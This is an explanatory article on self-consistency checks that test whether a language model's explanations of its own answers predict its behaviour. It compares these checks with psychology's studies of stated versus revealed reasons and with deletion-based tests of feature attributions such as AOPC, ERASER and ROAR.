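# Testing a model's account of its own reasoning against its behaviour: self-consistency checks and their earlier uses

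## What a self-consistency check is

A self-consistency check tests a system's account of its own reasoning against what the system does. A tester works out how the system must behave on another input if the account is right, then runs the system on that input. Most current work applies the check to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which will explain almost any answer on request. Before chatbots, researchers compared people's stated reasons with their choices, and the output of explanation software with the decisions of the programs it described.

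In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) give the example of a hiring assistant. They showed Llama 2, a language model from Meta, a résumé and asked whether the candidate was a good fit for a senior software engineering job, yes or no. The résumé listed a bachelor's degree in biology, and the model answered no. They then asked for an edit of five words or fewer that would make it answer yes, and the model replaced the biology degree with "BSc in CS". Finally, they opened a new session, without the earlier conversation, and asked the original question about the edited résumé, and the model answered yes.

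The edit serves as an explanation, which can be read as "I turned this person down because of the biology degree" or, more cautiously, as "I would have accepted this person with a computer science degree instead". The new session tests the cautious reading directly, but it is harder to say what the result shows about the bolder one.

In this exchange the model acts as a *classifier*, a system that sorts inputs into a fixed set of labels, here yes and no. Machine-learning papers call the label a *prediction*, even when it forecasts nothing. "Answer" or "decision" is less confusing here, because the tester also makes a prediction, based on the explanation. An *explanation* is any account of why the classifier answered as it did, whether or not it is an argument in prose, and a *self-explanation* is one the model itself produces. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju,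 2024) uses the review "The movie was boring but visually ok", which a model might label negative. Asked why, the model might give a *feature attribution*, naming "boring" as the word that counted. Or, as in the résumé case, it might give a *counterfactual explanation*, saying that the label would have been positive if "boring" had been "great".

Sounding right is a poor reason to believe an explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate *plausibility*, how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects "the true reasoning process of the model". They imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting parts of the input. It highlights random nouns and verbs when its answer is correct, and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People using this system would do better at their task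 because they would trust the answers with the nicer-looking highlights, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the system's decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judges should have no part in rating faithfulness. Someone who could tell by reading whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. A tester who can only put questions to the model therefore has to use its behaviour as evidence.

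### The four steps

Checks of this kind share a form, whatever the explanation looks like.

1. **The claim.** The model answers an input x, and its explanation makes a claim about that answer. In the résumé case: with a computer science degree in place of the biology degree, the model would say yes.
2. **The auxiliary assumptions.** These are the other things that must be true for anything to follow. The model must have taken the request to be about its own answer, say, and not about what a typical recruiter would want. It must also answer the same text the same way most of the time.
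3. **The prediction.** The claim and the assumptions together entail something about a test input x′. Here x′ is the edited résumé, and the prediction is a yes.
4. **The comparison.** The tester runs the model on x′ and sees whether the answer matches.

Let E be the claim, A the assumptions, f(x′) the model's answer to the test input, and S the set of answers that the claim allows. Steps one to three establish the conditional "if E and A, then f(x′) is in S", and step four is to observe f(x′). In the résumé example, S contains only one answer.

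Some checks need more assumptions than others. Madsen and colleagues also ask models to list the words in a film review without which they could not tell whether it is positive or negative. They then black out those words and predict that the model will answer "unknown" when given the redacted review. This prediction assumes that the model knows what a blacked-out word is and will answer "unknown" instead of guessing. The classification prompts used before and after the explanation therefore both mention redacted words and offer "unknown" as an answer. That helps, but Madsen and colleagues concede that nobody can completely verify that a model has understood a prompt as its author meant it.

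### What follows from a pass or a failure

If E and A together imply the prediction, and the prediction turns out false, then E or something in A is false, but we can't tell which from logic alone. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) includes an example of this ambiguity. A Llama model solved a school problem about the weight of a box of sweets and correctly answered 16 pounds. Asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, it changed the first quantity from 2 pounds to 3. The right answer to the revised problem is 22, but when the model was given that problem afresh, it answered 26.

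The claim "I would answer 25" therefore failed. The model may have been unable to predict its answer, or it may have been trying to write a problem whose *correct* answer is 25 and got the arithmetic wrong twice. In the second case, the failure is evidence about its arithmetic and how it interpreted the request.

Testers can narrow this down by checking the assumptions separately. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked models to guess from a person's age and education whether the person earned more than $50,000, and then to edit the person's details so that the guess would flip. Many edits failed to flip it. The models' guesses might have been unstable, so that the same edit could have worked on another try. To test this, they put the question to one model in fifty different wordings, at a setting that makes its output more variable,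 and found that 91.4% of the failed edits failed under all fifty. Instability therefore can't account for much of the failure, which makes it more likely that the explanations were at fault.

Passing the test doesn't prove the claim, because many other claims predict the same yes. Llama 2 may have turned the biologist down because the page had no programming keywords, in which case adding a Python course would have worked as well as adding a degree. Jacovi and Goldberg make a similar point about tests that compare explanations across similar inputs: a disproof needs only a suitable counterexample, while a proof would need a very large number of examples, or even the whole space of possible inputs.

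Madsen and colleagues write that negative results are *less* informative than positive ones. I think this statement and the earlier one are about different things, though they look like opposites.

 

Madsen and colleagues ask whether a model *can* explain itself. A failure with one prompt does not settle that, because another wording might have produced a good explanation. If the question is whether a particular explanation is faithful, a failure is usually more conclusive than a pass. They also call a counterfactual that passes "faithful", but passing establishes faithfulness only if faithfulness is defined as passing, and researchers dispute that definition.

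### Why the test needs a new session

A language model's answer depends on everything in the conversation so far. If the tester gives the model the edited résumé in the original session, the conversation already contains the request for a résumé that would get a yes, and the model may say yes because of that request.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues measured the effect of the earlier conversation by running the last step with and without it. On school maths problems, the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 gave its target answer in 6% of cases when it saw only the revised problem, and in 85% when it also saw the earlier conversation. For a Mistral model the figures were 0% and 86%. But on yes-or-no decisions about matters such as loans and medical treatment, keeping the conversation lowered the pass rate of Llama 3.3 70B from 90% to 77%. A tester therefore can't keep the earlier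 conversation and correct for its effect by subtracting a fixed amount.

One problem is that models tend to stick to answers they can see they have given. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, had Gemma 3 12B choose between two latitudes for a city, showed it advice that supposedly came from another model, and let it choose again. It changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer, and in 32.5% when it saw "xx" instead. The first answer also influences answers to related questions, which would include a question about an edited résumé. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, fixed a model's first answer to a question such as "Is chess a sport?" at yes or at no, and measured how far this moved its answer to a different question about chess. The two conversations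 differed in exactly one token (a word or piece of a word), so nothing else could have caused the shift, which appeared across 22 models.

### How much a pass is worth

Passing a self-consistency check is evidence that an explanation is faithful if unfaithful explanations tend to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that half of a model's explanations are faithful, that faithful ones pass 95% of the time, failing only when an auxiliary assumption does not hold, and that unfaithful ones pass 60% of the time, by luck or because the test is easy. Out of 1,000 explanations, 475 faithful ones and 300 unfaithful ones pass, so an explanation that passes has a 61% chance (475/775) of being faithful. Of the 225 that fail, 25 (11%) are faithful.

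A pass has moved the probability from 50% to 61%, and a failure from 50% to 11%. Nearly all of this turns on the 60%. If unfaithful explanations passed only 10% of the time, a pass would raise the probability to 90%; if they passed 95% of the time, as often as the faithful ones, it would stay at 50% and the check would be worthless. (The example treats faithfulness as all or nothing to keep the sums short. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather measure it by degrees.)

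With the invented rates, five independent passes would bring the probability to 91%. Repeating the check probably helps less than that, because an unfaithful explanation that passes once may well pass the other four times for the same reason.

Mayne and colleagues asked models to judge whether a house would sell for more than $1.5 million, given its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and then to change the house so that the answer would flip. OpenAI's o3 made edits that changed its own answer every time. But when the task was to make a house expensive, in 46% of cases o3 returned the largest one the data allowed, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. Anyone who knows that big houses cost more could have made that edit without knowing anything about o3, so we learn almost nothing from it about where o3's answer changes.

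When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest edit that would work, the average pass rate over seven models on the income task dropped from 97% to 36%. The five-word limit in the résumé example also restricts the size of the edit, though less strictly, and stops the model from inventing an entirely new candidate.

In practice nobody knows the figure that stands at 60% in the example, since nobody has a stock of explanations known to be unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, set out to make one. They altered the facts a model works from, so that two versions of it should give the same answer for different reasons. Asked whether Paris is the capital of France, one version should answer no because Berlin is, and the other no because London is. Each version's explanation is then unfaithful to the other version. A decent test should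 score a model's own explanation above the borrowed one, and Zaman and Srivastava call the rate at which it does so the test's *diagnosticity*:

D(F) = P(F scores u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

Here F is the test and u and v are the two explanations. Guessing gives 0.50. They tried seven existing tests (the résumé check was not among them) on two fairly small models and four tasks. Six of the seven scored below 0.50 in at least one combination of model and task. The seventh, which rewords the model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same, scored above 0.50 in all eight combinations, but never higher than 0.61, and in three of them the margin was too small to rule out chance. The scoring counts a tie as a miss, which puts tests that return only pass or fail at a disadvantage. The alterations also did not always work, least reliably in a task about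 analogies, so some of the supposedly faithful explanations may not have been faithful. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a test of faithfulness can tell the two kinds of explanation apart.

### Which claims a check can test

A claim is testable in this way if it rules out some behaviour, meaning that the set S excludes at least one possible answer. "I considered the résumé as a whole" rules out nothing, because the model could have considered the next résumé as a whole whatever answer it gives. "I took the degree into account" is barely more testable, because it doesn't commit the model to a different answer for a different degree. "With a computer science degree I would have said yes" is testable because it rules out a no when the résumé is changed to list that degree.

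Some claims can be checked but rule out very little. Madsen and colleagues point out that a model asked to black out the words it needs to classify a review could black out the whole review. It would then truthfully be unable to classify what was left, so its explanation would pass their check but be useless. They did not see models do this.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of a testable claim. When the model Gemma 3 27B explained a piece of computer code, it misstated the range of numbers that a function called randomNum could return. The function's two parameters were named "max" and "min", although the code did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. Another AI system proposed that the names had misled Gemma. If so, renaming the parameters should remove the error. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with the original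 names and in 1 of 30 with the names "a" and "b". A self-consistency check has the same form, except that the model being tested proposes the explanation itself.

When a model doesn't always give the same answer, the prediction can be a rate, as in the example. Karvonen and colleagues count the claim that an edit changes a behaviour as true if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it moves by at most 15. According to *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), how the input is edited can also affect both how hard a model's answers are to predict and how much its explanations help people predict them.

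Karvonen and colleagues use "explanation" to mean a claim about the model's behaviour, not about its internal computation. A *behavioural claim* is about what the model would do on some input, such as "without these words I could not answer". A *process claim* is about what happened inside the model when it answered, such as "I compared the degree with the job requirements and found that they did not match". The check tests behavioural claims directly. It can test a process claim only with further assumptions about how that process would affect the model's answers, and a different process might affect them in the same way.

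*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment that distinguishes behavioural claims from process claims. The experimenters showed a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly. Every run had the same transcript and therefore the same model state, so no choice that could differ between runs existed at that point. Once the model had output a choice, its later preference matched that choice in about 99% of continuations. If the model had output option 3, the behavioural claim "If you ask me again, I will say 3" would very probably be true, but the process claim "I had settled on 3 before you asked" would be false, even if the model kept answering 3.

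The stronger reading of the résumé edit, "I turned this person down because of the biology degree", is partly a claim about the process behind the decision, and the yes in the second session supports it only indirectly. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) put ten models through the same sequence of answer, edit and new answer. They similarly regard the edits as useful evidence about behaviour but warn against treating them as direct access to a model's internal reasoning. Whether a model that passes has looked inward at all is a separate question with its own criteria.

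### Two other uses of the word

"Self-consistency" is also the name of a majority-voting technique for improving a language model's answers. The user has the model work through the same question many times, with some randomness, and keeps the most common final answer. This technique compares the model's answers to one input with each other, but doesn't test whether its explanations predict its behaviour.

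Self-consistency can also mean agreement between answers to related questions, so the tester again compares a model's answers with each other. A model that calls a candidate a good fit should say no when asked whether the candidate is a bad fit, and rewording the question should not change its answer. Madsen and colleagues use "self-consistency check" broadly enough to include such work, for example Li and colleagues' comparison of a model's answer to "What is 7 + 8?" with its judgement of whether 7 + 8 = 15 is true or false.

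A model can answer consistently across repeated samples and rewordings of a question and still misdescribe its reasoning. Suppose a hiring assistant rejects every biology graduate. It rejects one such candidate in all forty samples and under every rewording of the question. Asked why, it says that the candidate lacks management experience. If the résumé is changed to include ten years of management experience but the degree stays the same, the assistant still rejects the candidate.

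## People's stated reasons compared with their choices

For more than sixty years, psychologists have compared people's stated reasons with their choices, to see whether the two match and whether people have any inside knowledge of what caused their choices. Inside knowledge is harder to test for, because a person can also guess the right reason without it.

### Stated and revealed weights

Doctors, personnel managers and stockbrokers make the same kind of judgement again and again, so a researcher can work out from their decisions what they pay attention to. The researcher gives a judge a long series of cases, each described by the same few factors, and collects a rating for each case. Regression, a statistical method, then finds the weighted sum of the factors that comes closest to the ratings:

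J = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₖXₖ

Here J is the rating, the Xs are the factors and the bs are the judge's *revealed weights*. The judge also says how much each factor counts, for example by dividing 100 points among the factors, and these are the *stated weights*. Psychologists call a judge's way of combining the factors a *policy*, and the method *policy capturing*.

Suppose a manager rates several hundred job applicants, each with a score from 0 to 10 for education, experience and references. She says she weights these factors 40, 40 and 20. A regression on her ratings, rescaled to add up to 100, gives weights of 70, 20 and 10. The two sets of weights correlate at 0.63, where 1 would mean they rise and fall in exact proportion. Even with that correlation, she thinks education and experience matter equally when education counts three and a half times as much. The difference could decide who gets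 a job. If one applicant scores 8 for education, 3 for experience and 5 for references, and another scores 4, 9 and 5, her stated weights put the second ahead by 6.2 to 5.4, while the regression weights put the first ahead by 6.7 to 5.1.

A correlation can also be high despite a large error, because it doesn't measure how far apart the weights are. If the revealed weights had been 34, 34 and 32, the correlation would have been a perfect 1, even though references would have counted almost as much as the other factors.

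*Parental rights or parental wrongs* (2024) reports that replacing the weights inferred from parents' choices with the weights they stated would have changed 464 of 2,828 choices between schools, or 16%. The other 84% would have stayed the same, but this is weak evidence that the stated weights were accurate, because almost any weights will pick a school that is better on most counts. When parents rated the importance of seven attributes of a school, their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.39 with the weights inferred from their choices.

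Revealed weights are estimates, and they become unreliable when the factors are correlated. If every applicant in the manager's pile had the same score for experience as for education, weights of 70 and 20 would fit her ratings exactly as well as 45 and 45, since only the sum would matter. When the correlation is strong but imperfect, regression can separate the factors, but it relies on the few applicants who score high on one and low on the other. Small random variations in her ratings of those few can therefore change the estimated weights substantially.

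Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, asks whether a judge who estimates people's intelligence from their school marks, and ignores their fathers' IQs, might still seem to use the fathers' IQs because the two go together. His answer is a *relative weight*, which is zero for a factor that the judge ignores in this way:

w = βr / R²

β is the factor's regression weight when all the factors are on a common scale, r is its correlation with the ratings, and R is the correlation between the ratings and the best weighted sum. The trouble is that w can also be zero for a factor that the judge does use. In one of Hoffman's numerical examples, two factors correlate at 0.71 and have regression weights of 0.80 and −0.57, but the second factor has no correlation with the ratings, so its relative weight is zero. Hoffman counts this in favour of his measure, since regression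 could assign such a weight to a fact that the judge never saw. But imagine a judge who credits applicants for their test scores and marks them down for the expensive schooling that raised those scores. His ratings could fit these figures exactly. If he said that he corrects for schooling he would be right, though the relative weight would seem to contradict him. Researchers who write their own cases can avoid the problem by varying each factor independently.

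### How well the weights agree

Hoffman had two judges rate the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information. A weighted sum of the nine closely reproduced one judge's ratings (correlation 0.95), but the weights that judge reported were well off for three of them. The other judge's ratings were less predictable (0.83), but that judge described the weights accurately, which suggests that judging consistently and knowing how one judges are separate skills.

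Hoffman also studied a psychologist who rated people's sociability from personality scores and said he looked for patterns, such as pairs of scores that mattered only when both were extreme. A model built to that description correlated with the psychologist's ratings at 0.88, while a plain weighted sum did slightly better, at 0.91. The psychologist had also overstated how much weight he gave the pairs. Hoffman suggests that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, though he admits his sample is one person.

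Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the field in 1971 and found "serious discrepancies" in every study that allowed a comparison of stated with revealed weights. Nisbett and Wilson, who are otherwise pessimistic about self-knowledge, noted in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that almost all of those studies also found some agreement. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025) found closer agreement, with the average correlation between a person's stated and revealed weights ranging from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. Between a third and a half of the participants also described their method of choosing completely correctly, two to three times as many as expected by chance. A sample of decision scientists had predicted that people would know substantially less about their weights.

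A mismatch need not mean that judges don't know their own policies. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, describes these studies as comparing two attempts to recover a policy, one by statistics and one by asking the judge. Either attempt can go wrong. Dividing 100 points is an odd task, and judges might know their policy without being able to put it into numbers. Research in which judges try to pick their own policy out of a set, including Reilly and Doherty's (1992) *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, suggests that they may recognise a policy they cannot state.

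*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* reports a test of this kind with 32 British family doctors. They were no better at identifying the prescribing policies they had stated than the policies produced for them by statistical analysis. If the stated policies came from introspection, one would expect doctors to recognise them more easily. Even a correct pick may not need much self-knowledge, because a doctor who knows only which factor she puts first can rule out every policy that puts another factor first.

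Even perfect agreement would not show how a judge reached the ratings. Hoffman notes that X + Y and the square root of X² + 2XY + Y² give the same number (as long as the sum isn't negative), so no rating could show which of them a judge had computed. He took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures. Policy capturing tests whether an account agrees with behaviour, so a judge who had memorised the right weights from a textbook would do as well as one who had learned them by introspection.

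### Whether outsiders would give the same reasons

Nisbett and Wilson studied whether people have inside knowledge of the reasons for their choices. In one experiment, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer raised it. In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and were later asked to name things such as a detergent. The word pairs doubled the average frequency of related answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the word pairs, but said they had answered "Tide" because it was the best-known detergent or because their mothers used it.

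Some of these explanations may be more accurate than they seem. If 10% of students would have said "Tide" without the word pair, about half of those who said it after the pair would have said it anyway. Nisbett and Wilson concede that subjects may often have been right that something else mattered more, and that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Nisbett and Wilson also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the subjects' reports.

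They argue that people usually give reasons by judging which causes would plausibly produce such an effect, using beliefs they share with everyone around them, rather than by looking inward. People can arrive at correct reasons the same way, and Norman Maier's 1931 experiment gives some support to this. His subjects had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. Many thought of swinging one like a pendulum soon after Maier casually set a cord in motion, and slightly under a third eventually mentioned this hint. But when Maier first showed people a weight twirling on a cord, which helped nobody, all of them credited the weight and denied that the real hint had played a part. So even the people who named the real hint may have done so only because it seemed the most likely cause.

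If people draw their stated reasons from shared beliefs, outsiders should give the same reasons. Nisbett tested this with Nancy Bellows in an experiment published in 1977. Women read a long file about a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters independently varied whether the file said she was attractive, was academically outstanding, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers made four judgements about the applicant and then said how each factor had affected each judgement. A group of observers, who never saw the file, answered questions such as how much they would like someone if they knew she was attractive. Because the experimenters controlled the factors, they could calculate each one's actual effect by subtracting the average rating without it from the average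 rating with it.

| Judgement | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' predictions | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

On intelligence the readers were very accurate, but the observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. On the other three judgements the readers did badly, and the observers made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. They would apply this standard to stated weights as well. Stockbrokers learn in training which facts about a company should count, so a stockbroker's description of a colleague's weights might predict his own weights as accurately as his description of himself.

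Comparing subjects with observers tests access to causes, which policy capturing does not. It is much less informative when both groups are right, because the readers may have looked inward while the observers guessed well. Shared mistakes are better evidence against access, since a reader who could see the real cause would not need the observers' mistaken theory. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that this comparison confounds the test. It also argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively and that cues about what the experimenters expected could explain their data.

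Each correlation in the table also rests on only five pairs of averages, one pair for each factor. If we treat those five factors as a sample of those the experimenters might have varied, a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. Averages can also hide what individuals know. If the spilled coffee endeared the applicant to half of the readers and annoyed the other half, and every reader knew how it had affected them, the average effect and the average report would both be zero. Critics who reanalysed the experiment found clear evidence that the readers did have some access to their mental processes, and urged researchers to look for the conditions under which people have it. *In Search of Introspection* (MacCoun, 1983) proposed that people may report causes accurately when they process information "mindfully".

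### Choice blindness

In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) remark that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, yet no experimental programme had continued it. Johansson and Hall's group had already found a way to catch individual people giving a false reason. In their first experiment, published in 2005, participants saw pairs of photographs of women's faces, chose the more attractive face, and then explained the choice while holding the photograph. In 3 of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected.

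*Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time and 70% in retrospect, after the experiment. Some of them justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. If a man says he chose a woman for her earrings, and the woman he chose wore none, the earrings can't have caused his choice. A single trial can therefore refute a stated reason, whereas the stockings experiment shows only that position influenced the group, not which shoppers it influenced.

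It is less clear what the swaps show about the reasons people give on ordinary trials. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that researchers compared the reasons given on swapped and ordinary trials for certainty, specificity, emotion and other features of language, and found no significant difference. We would expect this if people made up their reasons in both cases. But people might know why they chose a face and still describe what they see when shown the wrong photograph. Some may also notice the swap and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) presents pupil-size measurements and behavioural evidence of such covert detection, so people may have noticed more than the 13% of swaps they called out.

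Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that other researchers have replicated choice blindness in a variety of domains, and that people may like the substituted option more immediately after defending it. Such a shift would make later choices a less reliable check on people's stated reasons. A person offered the same two faces again may well pick the one he has just defended. His reason would then fit his new choice, although it played no part in the original one.

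### When verbal reports should be reliable

In 1980, K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to the general distrust of verbal reports. They argued that people can report what they have attended to while it is still in short-term memory. The best reports therefore come from people who think aloud as they work, saying what passes through their minds. Reports given straight after a short task are nearly as good. Reports become less reliable when the experimenter waits before asking, asks about many occasions at once, or asks *why*, because the person then has to fill in what memory doesn't supply. Asking for explanations during a task can also change how the person does it. A process that has become automatic may leave nothing in short-term memory to report.

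The main problem for Nisbett and Wilson's subjects was the kind of question they were asked, not delay, since most answered within minutes or seconds. To say whether position had influenced her, a shopper would have to know what she would have chosen if the stockings had been in a different order. That is a claim about her behaviour in a situation she was never in, so she could not settle it by remembering her thoughts.

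The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they intend, and some of the intermediate results of their thinking. One of Maier's subjects, a psychology professor, said that he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees as the solution came to him. Nisbett and Wilson accept that he had this image and that it may have helped, but they deny that it was the process that solved the problem. Ericsson and Simon consider a series of such intermediate results valuable evidence about a process, even if it leaves gaps.

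This sort of report can also be checked against behaviour. Suppose someone says, while multiplying 36 by 24 in her head, "four sixes are 24, carry the 2". If she really works this way, she should get 844 instead of 864 when she forgets to carry the 2. Finding that error would support her account of that step, but it would not show how she knew that four sixes are 24.

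## Removing the features an explanation calls important

Most classifiers output only a label, so explanations of their decisions usually come from a separate algorithm that examines the classifier and produces a feature attribution, here a score for each pixel or word. To test the attribution, researchers remove the pixels or words that supposedly mattered and see whether the decision changes. Madsen and colleagues name this test among the earliest uses of self-consistency checks. Strictly speaking, it is only a consistency check, because the explanation and the decision come from different programs.

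These classifiers usually give each label a probability or some other score, so a tester can detect a fall from 95% to 60% even if the answer doesn't change. But a score can fall for reasons unrelated to the explanation, and it can stay the same when the explanation is right.

### Removing the most important pixels first

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, set out the procedure for images. Their explanations were *heatmaps*, which give every pixel an importance, and they used these to rank squares of nine by nine pixels. Starting with the top-ranked square, they filled each one with random colours and recorded the classifier's score for its original label before moving on to the next. After 100 squares, they had replaced 15.7% of the image.

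If the ranking is good, the score should fall steeply at the start. Samek and colleagues summarise the fall as an "area over the perturbation curve", averaged over all images:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ (f(x₀) − f(xₖ)), summed from k = 0 to L

Here f(x₀) is the score for the intact image, f(xₖ) is the score after k squares are replaced, and L is the total number of squares replaced. Suppose replacing two squares lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.6 and then to 0.3. The AOPC is (0 + 0.3 + 0.6)/3 = 0.3. If replacing two squares at random lowers the score only to 0.85 and then to 0.8, the random AOPC is 0.05. The comparison with random removal matters because the score for any image will fall if the tester destroys enough of it.

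Samek and colleagues compared three kinds of heatmap on 5,040 images from each of three collections. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the classifier's score and divides it among the pixels by working backwards through the network, did best on all three. All five researchers had helped invent this method, but they argue that the test doesn't favour it because the test doesn't use the principle behind it. The sensitivity heatmap, which marks the pixels where a tiny change would move the score most, did worst. On the SUN397 collection, removing squares in order of sensitivity did less damage than removing them at random.

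One reason they give is that sensitivity measures which changes would make a picture look more or less like a car to the classifier, which may not be the same as what makes it look like a car now. The other is that the SUN397 pictures were unlike the classifier's training images. On pictures closer to those images, sensitivity did beat random order with the same classifier, at least for the first squares. This second reason raises a problem for the test itself, because a photograph with a hundred squares of coloured noise in it is also unlike the training images.

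### Removing words

For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two scores that many later tests resemble. The explanation is a *rationale*, a set of words from the text that supposedly supports the answer. If the model gives answer y to text x, and r is the rationale, the scores are:

comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without r)

ERASER's sufficiency score = p(y | x) − p(y | r alone)

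A good rationale should have a high comprehensiveness score, because the model becomes less confident without it, and a *low* sufficiency score, because the model is nearly as confident with the rationale alone. ERASER calculates sufficiency by comparing one input with a cut-down version of itself. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) uses the same word for a largely unrelated measure, the probability that other inputs to which an explanation applies get the same decision.

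Suppose a model is 95% sure that "The film was dull" is a negative review, and 97% sure about "The film was dull and boring". With some invented probabilities, the scores might look like this:

| Review | Rationale | p without it | p with it alone | Comprehensiveness | ERASER's sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The film was dull" | dull | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| "The film was dull" | film | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
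| "The film was dull and boring" | dull | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| "The film was dull and boring" | dull, boring | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

The first two rows show the expected results. In the third, removing "dull" changes nothing because "boring" is still there, and the same would happen if "boring" were removed instead. An algorithm that scored each word by removing it alone would therefore rate both as unimportant, though removing both takes the model from 97% to 55%.

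The explanation that the model answered "negative" because of "dull" can be read as two claims. The behavioural claim, that the model would have answered differently without the word, is false. The process claim, that the model used the word, may well be true. To predict from the process claim that removing "dull" will change the answer, the tester has to assume that nothing else in the review would lead the model to answer "negative". A comprehensiveness score of zero may only mean that this assumption was false.

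DeYoung and colleagues tested three attribution methods and a random ranking on seven collections of text, averaging the results from removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.187 for a method called LIME, 0.129 for attention weights, which the model computes as it combines the words, and 0.058 for the random ranking. Attention was therefore less faithful than LIME on these reviews by this measure, but it was more plausible, because it agreed much better with the passages that people had marked as evidence.

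LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven collections. This is less impressive than it sounds, because LIME itself alters the input many times, for example by leaving out words, and fits a simple model to the results. A deletion test measures the effect of removing words, which is close to what LIME has already measured. LIME's success shows that it measured this effect fairly well, but not whether the effect is a good guide to how the model treats an intact review.

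### The trouble with damaged inputs

Removing "dull" from "The film was dull" leaves an incomplete sentence, unlike the complete reviews the model was trained on. If the probability then falls, the cause may be the lost evidence, or the model may handle incomplete sentences badly.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much accuracy a classifier can lose because altered pictures differ from those it was trained on. Their classifier recognised 76.68% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy dropped to 0.5%. They then trained new classifiers on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. So most of the information was still there, but the first classifier hadn't learned to use it in such pictures.

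Comparing heatmap-guided removal with random removal doesn't fully solve the problem, because the two may damage the image in different ways. Removing the pixels a heatmap highlights might break up outlines, which could disrupt the classifier more than random speckles would, even if the classifier doesn't normally rely on outlines. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) adds that a model's response to unfamiliar inputs can depend partly on the random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes the starting point of its training. An explanation based on those responses would then partly reflect the choice of seed.

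In the first section's arithmetic, damaged inputs make unfaithful explanations pass more often, and redundancy makes faithful ones pass less often. Either effect makes the result less informative.

### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". An attribution method ranks the pixels of every image in the training and test sets by importance. The experimenters replace the top 10% with the average colour, train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. They repeat this for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, training five classifiers each time to average out chance differences. Because the new classifiers were trained on altered images, a fall in their accuracy is much less likely to be caused by unfamiliarity with such images.

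On three image collections, three standard methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did worse than random removal at every level. They also did no better than a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the classifier. Without retraining, the same methods had seemed to work. SmoothGrad, a popular technique that averages many noisy copies of a heatmap, didn't help, but two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, far outperformed random removal on all three collections.

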